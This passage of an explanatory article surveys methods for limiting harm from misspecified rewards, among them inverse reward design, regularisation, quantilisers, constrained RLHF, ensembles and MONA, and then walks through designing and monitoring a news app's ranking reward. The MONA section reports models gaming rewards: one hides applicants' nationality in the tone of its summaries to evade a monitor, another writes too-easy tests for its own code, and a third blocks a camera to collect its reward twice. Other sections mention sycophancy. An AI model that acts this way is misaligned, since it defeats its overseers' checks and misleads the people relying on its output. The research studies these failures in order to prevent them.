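The alternatives also differ in how much say they give users. Engagement at least responds to what each person does. Iyer argues that surveys do better because they capture what people "want to want". A survey-based reward still depends on users' answers, but a quality score or a rule for replacing political posts can override both what users do and what they say they want. Participants in the experiment had agreed to small changes to their feeds, but a platform could make the same changes without asking. One of the two rankers that clearly worsened people's reported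 experience was also among those that intervened most directly in political content.

Designers can influence surveys too. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

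Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it or enforce agreement. But their most explicit formula penalises moral outrage. Some Facebook employees had defended anger as essential to protest movements, and a classifier may not distinguish a protester's anger at a corrupt official from a partisan's contempt for a neighbour. Bridging also favours claims that both sides already accept, which can disadvantage a minority with a justified complaint.

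Letting people choose their own ranker would address much of the objection. Members of the team are building open-source feeds of this kind for Bluesky, a social network where users can choose feeds made by different people. But few people change their settings on most platforms, so the company that sets the default would still choose for almost everyone.

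## Which methods limit the damage when the reward is still wrong?

Better labels, surveys and quality scores bring a reward closer to the intended outcome, but each still leaves something out. Engineers can also change how a system uses its reward, so that a mistake in the formula does less harm. Most of these methods make the system more cautious, which reduces performance somewhat. Most of the evidence for them comes from simulations and benchmark tests.

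### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where it can. She expects only dirt and grass, so she leaves lava out of the reward. If the shortest route later crosses lava, the robot will drive into it.

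Inverse reward design treats the written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. The robot considers many possible true rewards and calculates how plausible each one is:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the set of weights the engineer wrote, w is a candidate for the weights she wanted, and P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees her formula. φ̃ describes the behaviour her formula produces in the situations she had in mind, such as the average number of steps on grass, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour under w. A higher β assumes a more careful engineer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every formula she could have written. A candidate is plausible if the behaviour her formula produces scores well under that candidate's weights, compared with the behaviour from the other formulas she could have written.

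Her test situations contained no lava, so a candidate that penalises lava fits her formula as well as one that ignores it. The robot then plans for the worst plausible candidate. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. The short route takes four steps, one of them across lava, and the long route takes seven.

| Route | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava costs 10 | Worst case |
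|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Long | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that follows the formula literally takes the short route, while the cautious robot takes the long one. In tests on grid maps where lava covered 5% of the squares, cautious robots entered it much less often than literal ones. Both kinds did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because they could mistake lava for the target.

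The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer in such cases, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a procedure for asking the user about the situations the system is most uncertain about. The calculation is also slow, because the robot has to work out the best plan for many possible rewards. The 2017 experiments used only small simulated maps.

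Inverse reward design offers little help if the reward was already wrong in the situations the designer considered, because the method relies on the reward producing roughly the right behaviour there. Facebook's staff had ordinary posts in mind when they gave comments a high weight, so the method would treat the resulting arguments in the comments as evidence of what the staff wanted.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

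Regularisation penalises a system for moving away from a baseline that people already trust, such as a chatbot before reinforcement learning. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out how much protection this gives. Its guarantee uses the earlier definition of a proxy, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline. This correlation must be positive, but it may not hold in situations that rarely or never occur under the baseline, as when the simulated cars stopped before the motorway merge.

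For such a proxy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement in a reward over the baseline, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the baseline. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the baseline's. If the system keeps a fraction q of the baseline's behaviour and does it 1/q times as often, χ² is 1/q − 1. The guarantee holds only if everything the system does is something the baseline sometimes does.

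Suppose that r is 0.8, that proxy scores follow a bell curve, and that the system keeps only the behaviour with the highest scores:

| Behaviour kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Lower bound on true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Top fifth | 4 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| Top tenth | 9 | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | −4.1 |

A negative bound means only that the theorem can't rule out harm. If the proxy's errors were ordinary bell-curve noise, the true reward would rise by about 2.1 in the last row. But a designer who doesn't know what the errors look like has no guarantee of improvement beyond roughly the top tenth.

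Chatbot developers already use regularisation, and Laidlaw and colleagues call a penalty on the KL divergence the industry standard. This penalty compares the system's individual actions with the baseline's, and it increases only slowly as behaviour becomes more unusual. They recommend penalising the χ² divergence instead, measured over all the situations the system reaches. In a simulation of diabetes care, a system gave slightly less insulin than the baseline each time because the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. Each dose looked normal, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

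They compared the penalties in four realistic simulations and a toy one. The table shows the true reward in the realistic simulations, and higher values are better.

| Simulation | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual KL penalty | Proxy, best χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
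| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was far worse than leaving the baseline alone. With the best χ² penalty, the system achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control but only 16% in pandemic policy. For the chatbot, the difference between the χ² and KL penalties was smaller than the variation in KL results between training runs. The figures also make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real developer can't observe.

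In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue that this guarantee is weak in the worst case. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy, and train the system to do as well as it can on the one where it does worst. In five simulated environments, their systems had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, designers can also use the method to see which weights would do the most damage.

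Regularisation preserves the baseline's faults as well as its strengths. For example, a feed that stays close to its current ranking will remain about as divisive as it is now. The penalty for moving away from the baseline can also be too weak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes the KL penalty alone as inadequate to prevent reward hacking.

### Choosing at random from the best options

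A quantiliser ranks the baseline's actions by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

If the baseline takes an action with probability D(a), a quantiliser takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's, as long as harm can't be negative. Suppose a human employee is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, and 10 of them cause one unit of harm each, so the expected harm is 0.01. If q is 0.1, the quantiliser picks at random from the 100 actions with the highest proxy scores. In the worst case, those 100 include all 10 harmful actions and the expected harm is 0.1, whereas a system that always takes the highest-scoring action could cause harm every time.

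The designer needs to know only that the baseline rarely takes harmful actions, not which actions are harmful. But the system gives up the highest-scoring options. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of actions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the best of 1,000.

The bound also weakens quickly when a system makes many choices. If a harm requires three particular actions in a row, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 could be up to 1,000 times as likely to cause it as the baseline. MIRI notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

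Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the theory favours quantilisers only when there is a limit to how far the proxy can underestimate an action. If the proxy's underestimates have no limit but its overestimates do, either copying the baseline or maximising the proxy offers a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games, using between 380 and 3,835 recordings of human play as the baseline. One was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than reinforcement learning in all three games, but in pinball and one other game they did somewhat worse than a system that imitated the human players. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the third game, which involved a hopping robot. The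 theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so the results did not follow the theory closely.

### Limits instead of penalties

Designers often subtract points for a known harm, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Similarly, a harmful post could top Facebook's feed even with its score halved. A constraint instead limits the harm no matter how large the reward is.

Suppose a company compares four ways of ranking a feed. It can either subtract 3 points from a ranking's score for each percentage point of harmful posts or reject any ranking in which more than 2% of posts are harmful.

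| Ranking | Engagement | Harmful posts | Score with penalty | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1% | 7 | Yes |
| B | 14 | 2% | 8 | Yes |
| C | 25 | 6% | 7 | No |
| D | 40 | 8% | 16 | No |

When only A, B and C exist, both rules select B. Once engineers invent D, the penalty rule selects D, but the limit still selects B. Raising the penalty doesn't bring B back, because B beats D only when the penalty is above 4.33, and by then A beats B. Under the limit, engagement is 26 points lower than it would be with D, but harm stays at 2%.

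Safe RLHF applies this idea to chatbots. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training behind InstructGPT. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, developers train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and then solve:

maximise average helpfulness − β × KL divergence, subject to average harm ≤ τ

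Training enforces the limit τ with an adjustable penalty. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), the standard procedure alternates between improving the chatbot under the current penalty and adjusting the penalty according to how far the chatbot is from the limit. The penalty keeps rising as long as the chatbot breaks the limit, so gains in helpfulness can't outweigh it forever.

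But a limit on the average can still allow serious harm to a minority of people. In the feed example, the company could show D to one user in seven and A to everyone else. Harmful posts would average exactly 2% and engagement would be 14.3, slightly better than B, but for the users shown D, 8% of posts would be harmful.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the adjustable penalty because it guarantees the limit only on average, and proposes a fixed penalty that applies only to harm above the limit. With a penalty of 4.5 points for each percentage point above 2%, the four rankings would score 10, 14, 7 and 13, so B would win. The penalty still has to be large enough. At 4.5 points, a fifth ranking with 50 points of engagement and 8% harmful posts would score 23 and beat B.

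*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tested a method that maximised a safety score while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. Helpfulness rose from −0.8867 to −0.6479 on the 74,000 training examples, just short of the requirement. It was −0.6287 on 7,000 new examples, and safety improved as well. Learned models supplied both scores, so the experiment shows that training can meet a minimum score, but not that people found the replies helpful.

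*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints. Social platforms do use simpler constraints. For example, Meta sets limits on other metrics when it tunes Instagram's value model.

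### Asking several reward models

A chatbot can exploit a reward model's mistakes, but it's harder to exploit several models that make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start. They tried combining the scores by using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

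Suppose four of five reward models give a flattering reply 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 9, while all five give an honest reply 3. Averaging the scores favours the flattering reply, 3.4 to 3. Using only the lowest score favours the honest reply, 3 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the honest reply, which stays at 3 while the flattering reply falls to about −0.5.

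Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a larger reward model standing in for human judgement. They mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 replies, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, those two rules also needed a small KL penalty (a weight of 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

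*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found less encouraging results with reward models trained on human comparisons. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, because all the reward models shared the same errors. Ensembles worked better when the researchers repeated the computationally intensive first stage of training for each model, instead of only the last stage. Even that wouldn't help against sycophancy if the people supplying the comparisons preferred flattery, since every reward model would learn the same preference.

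An ensemble of five models takes more compute to train and run than one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this by giving one reward model three separate outputs, which performed about as well as three full models. All three studies used other models to judge the results, not the users of a deployed chatbot.

### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training before further gains in the proxy reward start to lower the true reward. Stopping somewhat too soon may sacrifice little of the possible gain. On the earlier example curve for chatbots, the true reward peaks at a distance of 2.7. Stopping at 1.5 would give 88% of the highest possible gain, while continuing to 5 would leave 72%.

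A developer who can't see the true reward curve may have to stop optimising much sooner to be safe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule always stopped before the true reward began to fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a more targeted method. Researchers train a chatbot without restraint and compare its proxy score with a gold model's score to find the proxy score beyond which further increases stop helping. They then train a second chatbot to reach that score while staying close to its starting point. This makes better use of the proxy, but it requires an extra training run and a trustworthy second measure, which in a product would have to come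 from careful human evaluation.

### Short-sighted training with approval for longer plans

A short-sighted system has less incentive to change its users, but it also won't take a step that pays off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by adding a reward for steps that a human or another overseer expects to be useful. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest

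current reward + expected future rewards

while MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) chooses the action with the highest

current reward + overseer's approval

The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its results. In the earlier example of a feed with five sessions, jazz and outrage both earn 0.2 clicks in the first session, and news earns 0.3. If the overseer thinks the listener would be glad to discover jazz, it can add 0.2 to the reward for jazz and nothing to the reward for outrage. Jazz then scores highest, at 0.4, so the system plays it and has no incentive to cultivate a taste for outrage. With this method, the overseer decides which tastes are worth acquiring.

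The Google DeepMind team tested MONA on invented loan applications. A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

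Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in a way the monitor didn't detect. In the rewriting step, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it then used the tone to decide. With MONA, the rewriting step received no reward from the later decision, so the model had no incentive to hide a signal there. Its accuracy was about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

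In a programming task, the model wrote its own tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA resulted in lower measured scores but better code. In the third setting, a toy grid, the system could block a camera to collect its reward twice, and MONA prevented this too.

MONA's protection disappears if approval depends on what happens next. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the system learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up immediately, so MONA doesn't fix sycophancy.

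MONA's main drawback is that a system can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. They tested MONA only in these artificial settings, and for the systems of early 2025 they recommended closer monitoring instead.

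## How should a team choose, test and monitor a reward?

Technical safeguards can limit the harm from a poor reward, but a team still has to choose the reward, test it and notice when it stops working. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for research on how to measure whether a reward matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none. They developed a set of checks for self-driving cars instead. A team can combine these with methods from social science and lessons from large platforms in eight steps:

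1. State the intended outcome and whom the system affects.
2. List candidate measures.
3. Test whether each one measures what the team thinks it does.
4. Look for ways to score well and do harm.
5. Set limits that no score can override.
6. Launch in stages.
7. Monitor outcomes that the reward leaves out.
8. Revise the reward and record the reasons.

Suppose a small company runs a news app for a region with eight towns. The app has 40,000 regular users, and the company earns its income from advertising. Reporters, councils, clubs and residents add about 200 stories a day, which the app ranks by predicted clicks, comments and shares. The company wants a better reward.

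### Stating the outcome and whom it affects

The team begins by stating its goal without a metric: "Residents find out about local events and decisions in time to act on them." This goal rules out some apparent successes, such as a resident spending ten minutes reading about a planning application after the deadline for objections.

The feed also affects people who never open it, such as a man named in a crime story or the residents of a district that the feed makes look dangerous. Designers easily overlook them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Los Gatos, California, where navigation software recommended a short cut to so many drivers that it congested suburban roads, and the people who lived along the route had no say.

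### Giving those people a say

Readers, reporters and advertisers will probably disagree about what the feed should reward. If the company decides for them, it may miss something important. In Boston, developers designed software to set school start times and reduce racial disparities. Residents objected because the software left out constraints that mattered to them, and the city never adopted it.

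Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) described that failure in *WeBuildAI* and tested a more direct approach with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Its algorithm had to choose a recipient organisation for each donation, weighing fairness between recipients against the distance volunteers had to drive. Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipients and staff built individual models of how they would decide. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives more points for a higher place.

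The news app could use the same rule with a panel of 30 people whose models rank three stories. A story gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Fourteen models put an arrest first, a road closure second and a football result third. Ten put the football result first, the closure second and the arrest third. The other six put the closure first, the football result second and the arrest third. The closure wins with 36 points, although only six models put it first. The arrest gets 28 points and the football result gets 26.

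When Lee and colleagues tested their algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants trusted it, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. But a test on past data can't show how donors and drivers would respond to the new choices. The researchers also found that how people build a model may influence the beliefs they express through it.

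Participation would be harder to arrange for a commercial feed, because the app's advertisers and readers may not share a purpose in the way that the people around a food charity broadly do. The company would still decide how many seats each group gets, and the man named in the crime story is unlikely to get a seat. According to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), participatory projects in AI also lack shared principles, so a company could claim to involve its users after little more than a survey.

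### Testing what a measure measures

The app's team lists five candidate measures: clicks, reading time, whether people return, an editor's rating, and answers to the survey question "Did this story tell you something you needed to know?" Each one stands in for a story's usefulness, which nobody can observe directly. Social scientists call such a quality a construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts social scientists' methods for testing measures of constructs to computer systems.

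A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the thing it is meant to measure hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the model was probably measuring something else.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct and suits its intended use. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The table shows invented results from testing reading time for reliability and each of these aspects.

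| Test | Question | Result for reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Is the result stable when usefulness hasn't changed? | People read the same kinds of story for twice as long on Sundays |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | School news scores well, but so do long lists of court cases |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover what matters, and only that? | It misses notices that people can absorb in five seconds |
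| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Its correlation with survey answers is only 0.2 |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track some other construct? | Its correlation with the number of words is 0.6 |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | People who spend longer on a notice about a consultation are no more likely to respond to the consultation |
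| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded expectations? | People spend longer on news about their own town, as expected |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Contributors would start padding their stories |

The team could divide reading time by the number of words, which would deal with long articles but still undervalue short notices. It chooses the survey as its main measure and trains a model to predict the answers. The survey needs the same tests. If someone finds a story useful on Monday but not on Friday, for example, the answer may depend on their mood.

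Agreement between measures is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two tools for predicting whether defendants will reoffend would probably agree if both counted arrests, but both would miss crimes that didn't lead to an arrest. Errors can also vary between groups. On dating websites, men and women overstate their height, but men more often and by more. In the app, people reading in a second language may take longer over every story, so reading time would overstate how useful they find the news.

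The system's own decisions can also distort a measure. Guerdan and colleagues note that a treatment programme can improve patients' health while raising their medical costs, so using cost to measure health would make a successful programme look like a failure. In a feed, a story at the top of the screen gets more attention because of its position. The team should therefore test its measures on a small sample of stories shown in random order.

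If the company asked a language model to rate each story's usefulness, it would need to test those ratings too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as judges. Validity is a matter of degree for any measure, so the team has to decide how much error it can accept for this use.

### Looking for high scores that do harm

Individually sensible measures can add up to a dangerous reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and studied the rewards in ten of them closely. One of their checks was whether a reward ranks two outcomes as almost everyone would. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both scores, seven gave the crash the higher score.

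Another check finds the risk at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the chance of a safe arrival, this happens when

score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

If staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 10 and crashing scores −90, p is 0.9, so the reward favours driving unless the car crashes on more than one trip in ten. Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with a rough estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even the strictest reward would have favoured driving over staying parked at about 2,000 times that crash rate. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

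With a heavier penalty, however, a car that is still learning may score best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or temporarily reducing the penalty during training.

Leaving a slot in the feed empty is the news app's equivalent of staying parked. The team's draft formula gives 1 point for a click, 5 for a share, 2 for a "yes" in the survey and −20 for a complaint, each multiplied by its predicted probability. The team compares a false rumour that names a man as a burglar with a notice that the water will be off tomorrow.

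| What fills the slot | Click | Share | "Yes" in survey | Complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rumour | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Water notice | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rumour scores highest, partly because readers who believe it are sincere when they say they needed to know. It would score below an empty slot only if the complaint weight were below −70.

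Even that would accept too much risk. Suppose the editors would tolerate at most one such rumour for every 10,000 useful notices. By the same calculation as for the cars, the rumour would have to score about −9,000, which requires a complaint weight of about −450,000. An honest story that one reader in 1,000 complained about would then lose 450 points, so a few malicious readers could bury any story. No sensible weight solves this problem, so the team needs a rule outside the formula.

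Knox and colleagues' other six checks also have equivalents in the app:

- **Rewarding a method instead of a result.** At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, which can be wrong when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. The app would make this mistake if it gave points for including a photograph.
- **Loopholes.** A car can drive in circles to collect the same points for progress repeatedly. A contributor could split one story into five.
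- **Missing outcomes.** If a reward ignores passengers' comfort, the car may accelerate harshly. The draft formula ignores timing, so a notice could score well after its deadline.
- **Double counting.** A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both count damage to the car. Clicks and shares overlap because most people who share a story have also clicked on it.
- **Tuning by trial and error.** All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved well, which can fit the reward to one test setting. Weights tuned during a local election may not suit the rest of the year.
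- **Incomplete records.** Only one of the ten papers studied closely fully described its reward and related settings. The app's staff may not remember why a share is worth 5 points.

The first two of these are flaws, like the wrong ordering and the excessive risk, while the other four are warnings that need a closer look. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It describes driving as too complex for people to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour, and suggests starting with software that generates critical scenarios. The app's team could keep a file of 200 pairs of stories with an agreed order and rescore them whenever an engineer changes a weight. This would catch old mistakes quickly, but only the kinds somebody had thought to include.

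### Setting limits before the test

The team writes three rules. An editor must check any story that accuses a named person before the app ranks it. Warnings and deadlines must appear among the top five stories for the town they affect. Crime stories may fill no more than a fifth of anyone's feed. These rules have drawbacks too, since true accusations will have to wait for an editor.

The team should also decide before the trial which results would stop the launch, because a vague concern is easy to dismiss when the metrics look good, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

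### Launching in stages

The app's engineers first apply the new formula to last month's stories to see which stories it would have ranked highest. Staff then use the new feed for a week, and after that 5% of users get it for two weeks. If nothing breaks a limit, the company extends it to 90% of users and keeps the other 10% on the old ranking as a holdout.

A two-week test is long enough to find software faults and obvious harm, but its results can be misleading about long-term use. Early results later reversed both for YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos and for Facebook's test with fewer quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues report that removing the terms aimed at clickbait and "adsfarm" content had the biggest impact in the Facebook test.

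To see how such a reversal can happen, suppose clickbait makes each remaining user 0.4% more active but drives away an extra 0.1% of users every month. After one month, total activity is up by 0.3%. The gain disappears after about four months, and after two years activity is down by 2%. In a two-week test, the extra departures would amount to about one user in 2,000, which few experiments could detect.

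The two platform cases show that short tests can mislead, but companies publish too few of their long experiments to show how often this happens. It is also unclear from these cases how long a holdout should last. Facebook's result reversed at some point between one month and two years, so even the usual holdout of 6 to 12 months might have ended too soon.

A small company may also have too few users to detect small effects. If 60% of the app's users normally return the following month, comparing the 4,000 people in its holdout with the other 36,000 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.3 percentage points. It would probably miss anything much smaller. Finding no significant difference is therefore only weak reassurance, and the company may have to rely partly on what larger platforms have found.

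A holdout, like the polarisation experiments, can't show how contributors adapt. To test that, the team could switch four whole towns to the new reward six months before the other four, then compare what people write in the two groups. With only eight towns the comparison would be rough, but it could reveal a large change, such as a doubling of crime stories.

### What to monitor, for whom and for how long

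The team can't use the reward to detect harm that the reward leaves out, so it needs separate measures that don't feed into the ranking. Narrow survey questions tend to work better than broad ones, as Facebook's researchers concluded from their surveys. For example, when Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. Meta has also regularly surveyed people about whether they had experienced specific problems, such as bullying or misinformation, in the past seven days.

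Averages can hide serious harm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. YouTube's researchers have described a method that reduces the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user. Several platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop often saw large differences in effect by country, age or amount of use, while others found that most ranking changes had similar proportional effects on most groups.

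The app's team chooses five measures to monitor:

| Measure | Groups compared | Period | Reason for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who knew about a closure or deadline in advance, including people who don't use the app | Town, age, first language | Every three months | One group is 10 points below the average |
| Users who saw something false or abusive in the past week | All users, and the 5% who see most crime news | Monthly | A rise of a quarter |
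| Complaints from people named in stories | District | Weekly | Any accusation that an editor hadn't checked |
| Users who return | New users, long-standing users, holdout | Monthly for two years | A fall of 2.3 points compared with the holdout |
| Subject and length of new stories | Type of contributor | Every three months | The share of crime stories rises by a fifth |

The survey of residents comes closest to measuring the intended outcome. It costs too much to run for every story, so it can't be part of the ranking formula, but a few hundred interviews each quarter can show whether the formula is working.

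### Revising the reward and keeping a record

After six months, the share of residents who knew about closures and deadlines in advance has risen from 40% to 52% overall, but only from 41% to 42% in the two smallest towns. The team finds that few people there answered the in-app survey, so the model learned mostly what was useful to people in larger towns. The team shows the survey more often in the small towns and retrains the model. A new engineer would need to know all this before changing the formula again.

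Gilbert and colleagues propose a document for this purpose, called a Reward Report, which a team updates for as long as it runs the system. It has six sections:

| Section | What it records | Example from the news app |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when the reward was in use | The company's name and the launch date |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures inside and outside the reward, and known failures | Why the survey of residents stays outside the formula |
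| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can challenge it | How someone named in a story can complain |
| Implementation | How the team measures and weights each term, and where the data comes from | Why a share is worth 5 points |
| Evaluation | Test results, and how far they apply to real use | The 200 pairs of stories and the two-week trial |
| System maintenance | When the next review is due, what would trigger an earlier one, and a changelog | The problem in the small towns and the team's response |

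The changelog records what the team expected, what happened and what the team changed. Gilbert and colleagues consider it the main difference between their document and others about AI systems, which usually describe a model or data set at one moment. They suggest that a demand from a named group of affected people could also trigger an early review.

"Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning" includes an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, written with help from the chatbot's designers. The report raises questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead the designers to take it offline, and who could veto its public use. The paper also includes reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

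These examples show that outsiders can write such a report, at least when designers cooperate. Gilbert and colleagues did not test whether keeping a report improves a team's decisions, and a company could fill in every section with vague answers. A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), expresses the hope that standardised reports will eventually become part of a certification process, and names trade regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission as one audience.

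### Pressure from advertisers, regulators and courts

A team that follows this procedure may still not be free to choose the reward it prefers. The news app earns money when people see adverts. A water notice that someone reads in five seconds brings in less than a long argument about a burglary, so the new reward could reduce the app's income even if it serves residents better. Lee and colleagues write that social media algorithms aim to maximise profit and satisfy advertisers, often at the expense of privacy and healthy media consumption. But advertisers can also discourage platforms from simply maximising engagement, since they are one reason platforms demote sensitive posts.

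Article 34 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to minors, elections and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, and repeat the assessment before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The news app is far too small for these duties to apply.

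Article 38 requires the same large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's data to predict things like their interests. This version doesn't have to be chronological, so a platform could show everyone the most popular posts, which would still reward engagement. Few people may use the option. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 study that put the share of Twitter users who had opted out of the ranked feed at between 1% and 10%.

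In the United States, the strongest recent pressure has come from lawsuits over addictive design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the design was dangerous and failed to warn users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said the platforms had hooked her as a child and caused anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial. The features she blamed included recommendation algorithms and auto-play (Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026).

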